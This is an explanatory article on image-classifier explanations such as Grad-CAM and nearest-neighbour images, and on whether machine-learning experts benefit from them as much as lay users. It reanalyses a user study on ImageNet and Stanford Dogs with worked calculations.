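# Do machine-learning experts benefit from saliency explanations as much as lay users do?

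## Saliency maps, similar images and the task of checking a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lorikeet" or "ladle". Most are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a picture got a particular label. So researchers have built methods that return an explanation alongside the label. A saliency map is a heatmap over the picture that marks the regions that influenced the label. A nearest-neighbour explanation is a small set of training images that resemble the picture. Either should help a person decide whether to accept the label.

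Most tests of whether saliency maps help have used lay users, meaning people recruited without regard to their knowledge of machine learning. Someone who builds classifiers for a living might get more out of a heatmap because they know how it was produced, or less because they also know how much it leaves out. The calculations behind a heatmap are short enough to do by hand, and they make both outcomes plausible.

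### The label and the confidence score

The main classifier here is ResNet-34, a 34-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It was trained on about 1.28 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, sorted into 1,000 classes. Its layers turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into smaller and smaller grids of numbers, called feature maps. Each map records how strongly the image matches one learned pattern at each place. The last stage produces 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells. The network averages each map, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the 512 averages. The label is the class with the highest score.

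A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the confidence score is the largest share:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. With three classes scoring 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the confidence is 20.1/28.5, or 0.71.

A score of 0.71 means a 71% chance of being right only if the network is calibrated, meaning that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were not calibrated. The average confidence of a 110-layer ResNet was well above its accuracy, while that of a five-layer network of an older design was close to its accuracy. Calibration has since improved. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), most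 models are only slightly overconfident on images like those they trained on, though their overconfidence tends to grow as the images get less familiar.

Even an imperfect confidence score carries a lot of information, and an explanation has to add something to it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, which gave lay users and experts the same task, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) also measured how accurately the score alone can be used to accept or reject a classifier's labels. On roughly 50,000 ImageNet images, a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.05, which is nearly all of them, is right 73.40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.55 increases this to 80.79%. They chose the threshold on the same images, but this can hardly matter when there is only one number to tune.

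### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is probably the most popular way to make a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and ask how much each of them matters for the class in question. The gradient answers this cell by cell: it is the amount by which the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

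$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$ before softmax, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Take a toy network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and suppose that these are their values and the gradients of the "lorikeet" score:

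$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients average 2 for the first map and −1 for the second. So the weighted sum is

$$2A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&3\\-3&0\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}8&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

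and the heatmap is hot at the top left, lukewarm at the top right and blank along the bottom. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because those probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they kept them, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object they were after.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that the averaging step can highlight places that the network did not use. In the toy example, multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead of the average gives 4 and 5 in the top row and −6 and 2 in the bottom row. The top right now counts for more than the top left, the reverse of what Grad-CAM gave. In a network that feeds its last feature maps straight into one layer of weights, these cell-by-cell products are the actual contributions to the score, so Grad-CAM's result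 is wrong.

Draelos and Carin also prove that ResNet-34 does not have this problem. The network averages each feature map before applying the weights, so every cell of a map has the same gradient and averaging the gradients changes nothing. If the gradient is 2 in every cell of $G^1$ and −1 in every cell of $G^2$, both methods give 8, 3, −3 and 0. These add up to 8, which is the class score apart from a constant. For this network, then, Grad-CAM shows exactly which cells raised the score, though it has other limits.

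One limitation is resolution. A 7-by-7 grid covers some 50,000 pixels, so each cell stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as upsampling for visualization. This produces smooth blobs but adds no detail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that even with a finer grid of 14 by 14, the maps find the hand but cannot separate the fingers. ResNet-34's cells each cover four times as much area. A cell in a late layer also responds to parts of the image outside its own patch, so the edge of a blob means very little.

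The other limit is more serious and comes from the sum over $k$. In a trained network, one feature map might respond to stripes and another to pointed ears. Grad-CAM adds them all together, so the heatmap shows where the network responded but not what it found there. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this. Their map for "tiger cat" covers the cat but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat. The problem is worse for birds. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps usually settle on the head or upper body whatever the species, and so look almost identical. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which measures the contribution of named concepts, gives the example of an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A plain heatmap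 over the animal's hide would leave the viewer to guess between colour, texture and outline. People do make such guesses, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) counts this as a source of mismatch between what they think the model uses and what it does use.

Grad-CAM is also limited as a check on a label because it will produce a map for any class, whether or not the network favours it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, and the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" practically zero. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still landed on the cat. They present this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to locate cats, but it also makes a map centred on the animal weak evidence that the network has identified it correctly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives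 the example of a Siberian husky photograph, for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can be essentially the same. Grad-CAM does separate a cat from a dog when both are in the picture, but it has much less to distinguish when the choice is between two names for a single bird.

### Two other heatmaps, one of them a control

Extremal Perturbation produces a heatmap by altering the image instead of using gradients at the last layer. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix an area, say 5% of the image, and search for the smooth-edged region of that size that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. A small region can score higher than the whole image, as about 15% of one porcupine photograph did. Each region is a yes-or-no mask, so to get a graded map Nguyen and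 colleagues computed four masks, covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the pixels, then added them up and smoothed the total. Pixels in all four masks come out hottest. The highlighted area tends to be narrower than in a Grad-CAM heatmap, but it also marks a location without giving the reason for the classification.

The salient-object map looks much like the other two but does not explain the classifier's answer. It comes from PoolNet, a network that Liu, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Pooling-Based Design for Real-Time Salient Object Detection*, trained to outline the most visually distinctive object in a picture. PoolNet uses neither ResNet-34 nor the label, so its map for a given photograph is the same whatever ResNet-34 answers. This makes it a useful control, because people may try harder when they get any explanation at all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this as the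 reason for including a map that is independent of the model. Nguyen and colleagues also gave all three heatmap groups the same instructions for reading the maps. If users do as well with the salient-object map as with Grad-CAM, any help they get does not come from information about the classifier.

### Three similar images

The nearest-neighbour explanation, 3-NN for short, skips heatmaps altogether. It uses the network's internal numbers as coordinates. ResNet-34's last convolutional stage outputs 512 maps of 49 cells, or 25,088 numbers, so every image is a point in a space with that many dimensions, the feature space. Images that set off similar responses lie close together. The method measures closeness by L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line kind:

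$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \big(f_i(x)-f_i(x')\big)^2}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the $i$-th number for image $x$. Nguyen and colleagues tried all four main stages of the network in a pilot and found the last one the most effective.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Say the input is a bee-eater, a slim bird, and sits at (2, 3). Say also that the classifier's rule for telling two birds apart comes down to "lorikeet if the coordinates add up to more than 4.5". They add up to 5, so the label is "lorikeet", and it is wrong. The training set holds these images:

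| Training image | Class | Coordinates | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | lorikeet | (5, 3) | 3 |
| Q | lorikeet | (2, 7) | 4 |
| R | lorikeet | (6, 6) | 5 |
| S | lorikeet | (8, 11) | 10 |
| T | bee-eater | (2, 2) | 1 |
| U | bee-eater | (1, 3) | 1 |

The two bee-eaters are the closest images overall, but 3-NN searches only within the predicted class, so it returns P, Q and R instead.

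Taking the three images only from the predicted class makes the method useful for catching errors. When the label is wrong, the images show the wrong class, and the person can compare them with the input. ResNet-34 confused African chameleons with walking sticks (the insects) and horse carts with grocery stores, errors that a person can spot at a glance. If the label is "lorikeet", even the nearest lorikeet images may be far from the input, but the comparison doesn't depend on sensible distances because the person judges the photographs by eye.

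Showing similar training images works less well when the classes look alike. The photographs give little help in telling a Cardigan from a Pembroke corgi, or an Eskimo dog from a malamute. When the label is wrong, the selection even works against the checker, because it picks the images most like the input from the thousand or so training images of the wrong class. *PCNN* (2023) notes that neighbours from the top class alone can fool people into accepting wrong labels in this way, and proposes taking one neighbour from each of several probable classes instead. When the label is correct, the same selection helps. For example, ResNet-34 correctly labelled a photograph of partly hidden African hunting dogs, but with low confidence, and 3-NN found close-ups of the same species that made the label much easier to believe.

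### Checking a label

In the verification task, a person sees an image, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and answers yes or no to whether the label is right. Some people also see an explanation. In the version Nguyen and colleagues ran, the instructions described the classifier as a robot called Sam. After five practice questions with feedback, each participant worked with one kind of explanation throughout.

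One of their images shows a bee-eater that ResNet-34 labelled "lorikeet", so the correct answer is no. The image is adversarial, which means that the researchers had changed its pixels by tiny amounts calculated to make the network fail, but a person can still plainly see the same bird. Participants did not know that such images were included.

A person who sees only the confidence score has to rely on knowing what a lorikeet looks like. The score is probably little help, since it comes from the same calculation that produced the wrong label. Grad-CAM adds a blob on the bird, which is also where the blob would be if "lorikeet" were correct. Extremal Perturbation would mark the parts of the bird that raise the lorikeet score most, without showing which features of those parts matter. The salient-object map marks the bird because it is the most conspicuous thing in view. The three neighbours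 are lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters do not have.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, reports a similar general criticism, that the maps do not let people verify a prediction. This is a little too strong, because a viewer would have had good reason to answer no if the heat for "lorikeet" had fallen on a branch. But classifiers often go wrong while responding to the right object, and then the map does not reveal the error.

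The advantage of showing nearest neighbours is also smaller than the bee-eater example suggests. Before each question, every participant, including those given no explanation, read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training images of that class. ResNet-34 had labelled all three correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. So everyone judging the bee-eater had already seen three lorikeets. 3-NN added three more, chosen for their likeness to the picture in question and available while the participant decided.

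## What it means to benefit as much, and who counts as an expert

Experts can outscore lay users on the verification task even if the explanation helps them less than it helps lay users, or doesn't help them at all. Telling these cases apart requires subtracting each group's score without the explanation from its score with it, then comparing the two differences.

### Benefit and the expertise effect

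Write $A_g(e)$ for the team accuracy of group $g$ with explanation $e$, meaning the share of cases in which a person helped by the classifier decides correctly. Write $A_g(0)$ for the same kind of user in the confidence-only condition, where people see the label and the confidence score but no explanation. The benefit $B$ is what the explanation adds for that group, and the expertise effect $\Delta$ is the experts' benefit minus the lay users':

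$$B_g(e)=A_g(e)-A_g(0),\qquad \Delta(e)=B_{\text{expert}}(e)-B_{\text{lay}}(e)$$

With some invented numbers:

| | Confidence only | With a heatmap | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay users | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Experts | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The experts are far more accurate in both conditions, but their accuracy improves half as much, by 3 percentage points compared with 6 for lay users, so the expertise effect is −3 points. The experts benefit more if we measure the share of errors removed. The heatmap removed 3 of their 10 errors per hundred, nearly a third, and 6 of the lay users' 30, a fifth. Percentage points still seem the better measure, since they count the extra correct decisions that people make.

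Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define benefit in the same way, but for any score and not just accuracy, and call it the behavioural value of an explanation. They treat it as a causal effect, which researchers can measure by choosing at random who sees the explanation. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so even a well-measured $\Delta$ leaves open whether the difference comes from machine-learning knowledge or from something else that experts have more of, such as patience with dull image tasks.

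Benefit also depends on how often the classifier is right. If a fraction $q$ of the labels are correct, people accept a share $a$ of those and reject a share $r$ of the wrong ones, then

$$A = q\,a+(1-q)\,r$$

Suppose a heatmap makes experts more suspicious, so that $a$ falls from 90% to 86% and $r$ rises from 60% to 68%. Their accuracy rises by 2 points if half the labels are correct, but falls by 1.6 points if 80% are correct. The heatmap reduces over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong labels, equally in both cases.

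Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for these measures. Müller notes that saliency maps often raised people's stated trust in a classifier without improving their joint performance with it. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) also found a mismatch between ratings and performance when the explanations were similar images. They asked 96 English speakers to judge a network's labels for handwritten digits, some in ordinary numerals and some in the Kannada script of southern India, always with three nearest neighbours on the screen. Of the wrong labels that participants judged either right or wrong, they caught 77% with the familiar digits and 43% with the Kannada ones. Yet they rated the neighbours shown with wrong labels as more helpful for the Kannada digits (3.71 out of 5) than for the familiar ones (3.49).

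It isn't clear which group is more prone to this. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people new to AI gain less from explanations but are more likely to feel satisfied. In contrast, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) reports that, among human-resources managers using a recruiting system, those with high AI literacy were more likely to feel that explanations helped but understood less when tested.

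### Three claims about experts

"The result holds for experts too" could mean any of these:

| Claim | In symbols | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts benefit from an explanation | $B_{\text{expert}}(e)>0$ | Experts with and without it |
| Experts benefit as much as lay users | $\Delta(e)\approx 0$ | Experts and lay users, each with and without it |
| Experts do best with the same explanations as lay users | Same order of $A_g(e)$ in both groups | Experts and lay users with each explanation |

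The ranking in the last row is based on accuracy, not stated preference. It is the easiest claim to test, because it needs no confidence-only group, but also the weakest. Suppose that similar images give 80% accuracy for the lay users in the earlier example and 97% for the experts. Both groups then score 4 points higher with similar images than with heatmaps. If nobody had tested the experts without an explanation, their baseline could be the 90% in the earlier table. It could also be 98%, in which case both explanations lowered their accuracy, or 80%, in which case experts gained 13 points from heatmaps and 17 from similar images, compared with 6 and 10 for lay users.

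The unknown baseline does cancel when the question is how much better one explanation is than another:

$$B_{\text{expert}}(e_1)-B_{\text{expert}}(e_2)=A_{\text{expert}}(e_1)-A_{\text{expert}}(e_2)$$

Nguyen and colleagues compared 11 experts with lay users, but they gave each expert either Grad-CAM or 3-NN and had no baseline group of experts who saw only the model's confidence. Their study can therefore compare the two explanations, but it can't show whether either one helped experts. Müller cites it as showing that AI experts gained no more from saliency maps than laypeople did, which may be true but can't be established by this study without that baseline.

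Other studies lack different comparison groups. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes one experiment in which dermatologists and trainees got a model's second opinion on skin diseases, and another in which 104 lay people got a model's help with Blackjack. Only the Blackjack experiment included people who saw no explanations, and the tasks were different, so we can't compare the benefit of explanations across the two experiments. Ford and Keane avoid the problem of different tasks by testing the same people on both scripts. But everyone saw neighbours with every label, so the 34-point gap between the scripts is a gap in accuracy and might be just as wide without the neighbours.

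Equal benefit is also the hardest claim to test statistically, because $\Delta$ combines the errors of four averages. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points and each group has 30 people, the standard error of $\Delta$ is $8\sqrt{4/30}$, or about 2.9 points. The invented effect of −3 would be barely larger than its standard error. Even if $\Delta$ doesn't differ detectably from zero, the true difference could be several points.

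### What an expert might know

At least four kinds of knowledge could matter when someone uses an explanation to check a label. The first is knowledge of the explanation method, such as the fact that Grad-CAM will draw a map for any class. The second is general machine-learning knowledge, such as the fact that classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar images. The third is knowledge of the subject, which lets someone tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet. The fourth is practice at the task, which comes from checking many labels and finding out which were wrong.

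In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert, because someone can have plenty of one kind of knowledge and none of another. They sort knowledge by type and by context. The types are formal (textbook theory), instrumental (using the tools) and personal (what people pick up from experience). The contexts are machine learning, the subject of the data and the wider social setting. Of the 58 interpretability papers they classified, 15 described people with formal knowledge of machine learning and 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of it. Only 2 mentioned personal knowledge of machine learning, which is the closest match to practice.

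Three awkward cases show why one scale won't do:

| | Method | Machine learning | Subject | Practice at checking labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who has never heard of Grad-CAM, checking X-ray labels | None | Little | Excellent | Little |
| Grad-CAM researcher judging dog breeds | Excellent | Excellent | Ordinary | Perhaps some |
| Data scientist who works only with tables, judging everyday photographs | None | Good | Ordinary | Little |

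The radiologist is a domain expert, someone who knows the subject of the images. If the heatmap for "pneumonia" highlights the patient's shoulder, the radiologist will see that something is wrong. But they might also mistake the edge of the highlighted area for the edge of the disease, which a 7-by-7 grid is too coarse to show.

The Grad-CAM researcher would not make that mistake. The researcher counts as a machine-learning expert because the term covers people who know how classifiers and their explanations work, whatever they know about the pictures. But the researcher doesn't know dogs, and so is in much the same position as anyone else who doesn't when shown a malamute labelled "Eskimo dog".

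The data scientist is harder to classify. They know about overfitting and calibration, and may have used other attribution methods on spreadsheet data, but have no particular reason to know what a convolutional feature map is. They don't yet meet the definition, but probably would after an hour's reading, whereas learning 120 dog breeds would take much longer.

Subject knowledge also has more than one dimension. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) represents each user by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each visual concept the classifier relies on. In its artificial example, one user can tell objects apart by colour but not by shape, and another does the reverse. The two would need different example images, although they might score the same on an expertise questionnaire.

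Studies rarely measure knowledge in this much detail. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately, and notes that most studies rely on people rating their own knowledge. Such ratings can be inaccurate, as the overconfident human-resources managers show.

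People who have one kind of knowledge often have the others too. Nguyen and colleagues recruited doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision who knew both their explanation method and the ImageNet photographs. Familiarity with those photographs is partly knowledge of the subject. In the study of lay users, they estimated that already knowing a class accounted for roughly 1 to 6% in accuracy, which could produce or hide an expertise effect of 3 points.

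### Reasons to expect more, less or the same

Experts may benefit more because they know how to interpret the map. A lay user may take a map that highlights the bird as confirmation of "lorikeet", whereas an expert knows this is weak evidence and becomes suspicious only when the map centres on something like a branch. If so, $\Delta$ should be positive, mostly because of cases where the label is wrong. This could happen even if experts learned nothing from the map, because if they ignore it while it misleads lay users, their benefit is zero and the lay users' is negative. The experts' advantage should also be larger with Grad-CAM than with the salient-object map, which doesn't depend on the classifier.

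Studies of other tasks offer some support for this. The 2024 survey of user studies concludes that experts usually gain more than novices, though it counts AI and subject expertise together. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 36-person study of a system that builds models automatically, in which only machine-learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. Their training applies there because the task concerns the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites earlier work on a task closer to label checking, in which incorrect explanations lowered classification accuracy, particularly for non-experts.

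Experts might instead gain less because they need less help. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how images relate to true labels, gains nothing from an explanation computed from the image and the prediction, since the explanation contains no information that the image lacks. Explanations can only help people whose unaided decisions leave some of the image's information unused, and the amount left unused limits how much they can improve.

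Their reanalysis of two earlier text experiments fits this. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, which is a good reason to include a control like the salient-object map. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations added little to what they already knew, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

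This account predicts that experts will have a higher confidence-only score than lay users, and that $\Delta$ will be negative but closer to zero on images where both groups start with the same score. Its weakness is that people approach the ceiling on a bird photograph mainly by knowing birds. A Grad-CAM researcher is no closer to it than anyone else, unless knowing how classifiers fail already helps them spot errors from the label and confidence score alone.

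A stronger version predicts that explanations harm experts. Educational psychologists have a name, the expertise reversal effect, for the way support that helps beginners can hold back people who know more. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 effects from 60 studies and found that students with little prior knowledge learned about half a standard deviation more with high support, while those with a lot learned more with low support. This evidence is only suggestive for heatmaps, because the students were learning material rather than checking a classifier. "Expertise" in this literature also means narrow knowledge of the task, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A doctorate in computer vision might therefore not count.

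The argument for no difference is that people lack information about the image, and knowing the method doesn't supply it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that once people can see the model's label, an explanation derived only from the model cannot help them spot its errors unless they bring some intuition about the task itself. They imagine an alien sorting articles by topic without understanding human language. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model links this string to sports, but it cannot tell whether the model is right. Someone who already knows the true label can spot every error without an explanation. Only people in between can benefit, because they know enough about birds to use a hint but still need one.

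If knowledge of Grad-CAM does not count as intuition about the task, $\Delta$ should be close to zero for experts and lay users who know the same amount about birds. Teaching lay users how the heatmap works should then have little effect, while teaching them about birds should have a large one. The argument has two gaps. First, experts know from experience that classifiers often rely on backgrounds. This is knowledge about model error, and Chen and colleagues allow that an explanation can activate such knowledge. Second, the theorem fits 3-NN less well than Grad-CAM, because the neighbours are photographs labelled by people and so give information about what lorikeets look like as well as about the network.

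These predictions could all be partly right and cancel each other out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, experts tended to discount even good advice and novices tended to follow even bad advice. If a heatmap made experts catch more wrong labels but also reject more right ones, their overall accuracy could stay the same, and $\Delta$ might be near zero even though experts were using the map quite differently. A study can detect this only if it reports accuracy separately for right and wrong labels.

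## What 320 lay users did with saliency maps and similar images

In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 320 lay users checked whether ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Of these, 161 saw photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other 159 saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, whose 120 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the same network could label them. The researchers expected the dogs to be harder because most people are more familiar with everyday objects than with dog breeds.

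### The participants and the images

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them reported English as their first language, and they were 18 to 77 years old. Each person worked in one of five conditions: the confidence score alone, or the score with a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a salient-object map or 3-NN. Each condition had 30 to 35 people per collection.

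Each participant answered 30 questions that counted and ten hidden attention checks, where the label was plainly right or plainly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues dropped anyone who missed even one check on ImageNet, or more than two on Dogs, so the ImageNet results come from unusually careful lay users. The rule could also have made the groups slightly unequal, because people saw their group's explanation while answering the checks. If 3-NN made obvious errors easier to catch, more careless people would have stayed in that group.

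Each collection had 450 images. ResNet-34 labelled 150 of them correctly and 150 wrongly, and the other 150 were adversarial images, which it also mislabelled. The researchers sorted the images by whether the confidence score would help or mislead someone checking the label. An easy image has a right label with a confidence of at least 0.8, or a wrong label with a confidence below 0.3. A hard image is the reverse, with a right label at low confidence or a wrong label at high confidence. Medium images have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6.

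Two in three labels in this mix are wrong, whereas ResNet-34 mislabels about one in four ordinary ImageNet photographs. Someone who answered "no" every time would score 67%.

Everyone, including the confidence-only group, saw a definition and three random images of the predicted class before each question, so the experiment measured only what a second set of images adds. Similar images might help people more if they have no other examples.

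### Accuracy on the study's own mix

These are the averages of individual scores over natural and adversarial images together, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Condition | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% (8.25) | 61.71% (11.39) |
| 3-NN | 76.08% (5.86) | 57.20% (10.58) |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% (8.11) | 60.56% (9.27) |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% (6.88) | 56.67% (10.57) |
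| Salient-object map | 72.06% (7.63) | 61.67% (10.87) |

On ImageNet, the benefit was 0.1 points for Grad-CAM and 3.6 for 3-NN. Nguyen and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses the rank order of individual scores. 3-NN users did significantly better than users of Grad-CAM and of the salient-object map (p < 0.035), and the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from each other. Nguyen and colleagues do not list the difference between 3-NN and confidence-only as significant. Based on the averages and spreads, that difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the true benefit of 3-NN could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7 points. The Grad-CAM estimate is no more precise, so a true gain or loss of 4 points would be compatible with it.

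On Dogs, 3-NN lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and Extremal Perturbation by 5.0. Users of either method did significantly worse than the confidence-only and salient-object groups (p < 0.024). The evidence of harm is only moderate, because an ordinary calculation from the averages puts both losses at less than two standard errors. Grad-CAM users scored 1.2 points below the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All five groups scored below the 67% that a person would get by rejecting every dog label.

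### From the study's mix to ordinary photographs

A mix with so many wrong labels is useful for studying errors, but it says little about how often people would be right in practice. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy on natural images alone, weighting each group of images by how common it is. The table gives the ImageNet groups:

| Label | Confidence | Share of natural images | Confidence only | Grad-CAM | 3-NN |
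|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 or more (easy) | 67.8% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Right | 0.4 to 0.6 (medium) | 7.9% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| Right | Below 0.3 (hard) | 2.0% | 75.5% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | Below 0.3 (easy) | 7.4% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 88.6% |
| Wrong | 0.4 to 0.6 (medium) | 9.4% | 59.2% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Wrong | 0.8 or more (hard) | 5.6% | 43.2% | 40.2% | 44.8% |

Multiplying Grad-CAM's benefit in each row by that row's share gives its benefit on ordinary photographs:

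$$0.678(5.8)+0.079(1.6)+0.020(3.3)-0.074(1.1)+0.094(1.2)-0.056(3.0)\approx 4.0$$

Almost all of the benefit on natural photographs comes from the first row, where Grad-CAM users were better at accepting correct labels that the network was sure of. Such images make up 68% of natural photographs but only a ninth of the experiment's 450 images, so the same improvement adds only 0.6 points to the experiment's result. Small losses on wrong labels, both natural and adversarial, cancelled most of the gain on correct labels in the experiment, leaving an overall benefit near zero.

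The four-point benefit depends on very few decisions. The percentages in the first row come from 8 mistakes in 103 decisions with the confidence score alone, and 2 in 101 with Grad-CAM. Even if every decision were independent, the standard error of the benefit would be about 2.2 points. So the weighted result does not establish that Grad-CAM helps on ordinary photographs, though it does explain how the same data can give a benefit of either zero or four points.

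The weighted accuracies recalculated from the results for each group match the published totals, except that the share of hard wrong ImageNet images should be 5.58%, not the printed 5.53%. The accuracies on adversarial images below are calculated from the published percentages and numbers of trials.

| Condition | Natural ImageNet | Adversarial ImageNet | Natural Dogs | Adversarial Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
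| Confidence only | 84.79% | 71.0% | 76.45% | 68.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 88.77% | 69.9% | 79.78% | 64.8% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87.97% | 74.8% | 76.03% | 58.6% |
| Salient-object map | 86.95% | 71.7% | 75.05% | 67.2% |
| 3-NN | 88.22% | 75.1% | 82.88% | 58.2% |

Weighting changes the order of the methods. On natural ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM is level with 3-NN or slightly ahead. On natural dog images, 3-NN goes from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 6.4. Its users accepted 97% of the dog labels that were right and confident, which make up 71% of the natural total, compared with 87% in the confidence-only group. They were also much worse at rejecting wrong labels, which lowers their score a lot under the experiment's mix of labels.

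The salient-object map, included as a control, gave a benefit of 2.2 points on natural ImageNet photographs, more than half of Grad-CAM's. With so few errors in the data, it is hard to say how much of Grad-CAM's remaining advantage is real.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with the confidence-threshold rule, but on different sets of images. The rule's accuracy, 80.79% on ImageNet and 81.14% on Dogs, covers the whole collection, while the estimates for people leave out confidences from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, about a fifth of the images. From this comparison, they conclude that people given only the label and score beat the rule by 4 points on ImageNet, and that only 3-NN users beat it on Dogs. If we apply a rule to the same six groups of images as people saw, the advantage disappears. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.6 correctly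 judges the easy images and the medium ones with wrong labels. It is right 84.5% of the time, practically the same as people given only the label and score. On Dogs, a rule that accepts labels with a confidence of at least 0.4 is right 84.6% of the time, which is better than all five groups of people, including the 3-NN users.

### Better discrimination or readier acceptance

An explanation can raise the number of right labels that people accept simply by making them more trusting. To separate this from a real improvement in telling right from wrong, we can use a measure from signal-detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each label gives the person some impression of how well it fits, that right labels fit better on average, and that the person accepts whatever lies above a personal cut-off. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance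 between their centres in standard deviations:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of right labels people accept, $F$ is the share of wrong labels they accept, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A more trusting person has a lower cut-off, which raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves d′ the same.

The confidence-only group accepted 85.62% of the right labels on natural ImageNet images and rejected 60.80% of the wrong ones, so $F$ is 39.20%. The two positions are 1.063 and −0.274, and d′ is 1.34. The other groups come out as follows:

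| Condition | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% | 1.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14% | 59.38% | 1.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67% | 60.31% | 1.37 |
| Salient-object map | 83.77% | 60.42% | 1.25 |
| 3-NN | 89.28% | 63.33% | 1.58 |

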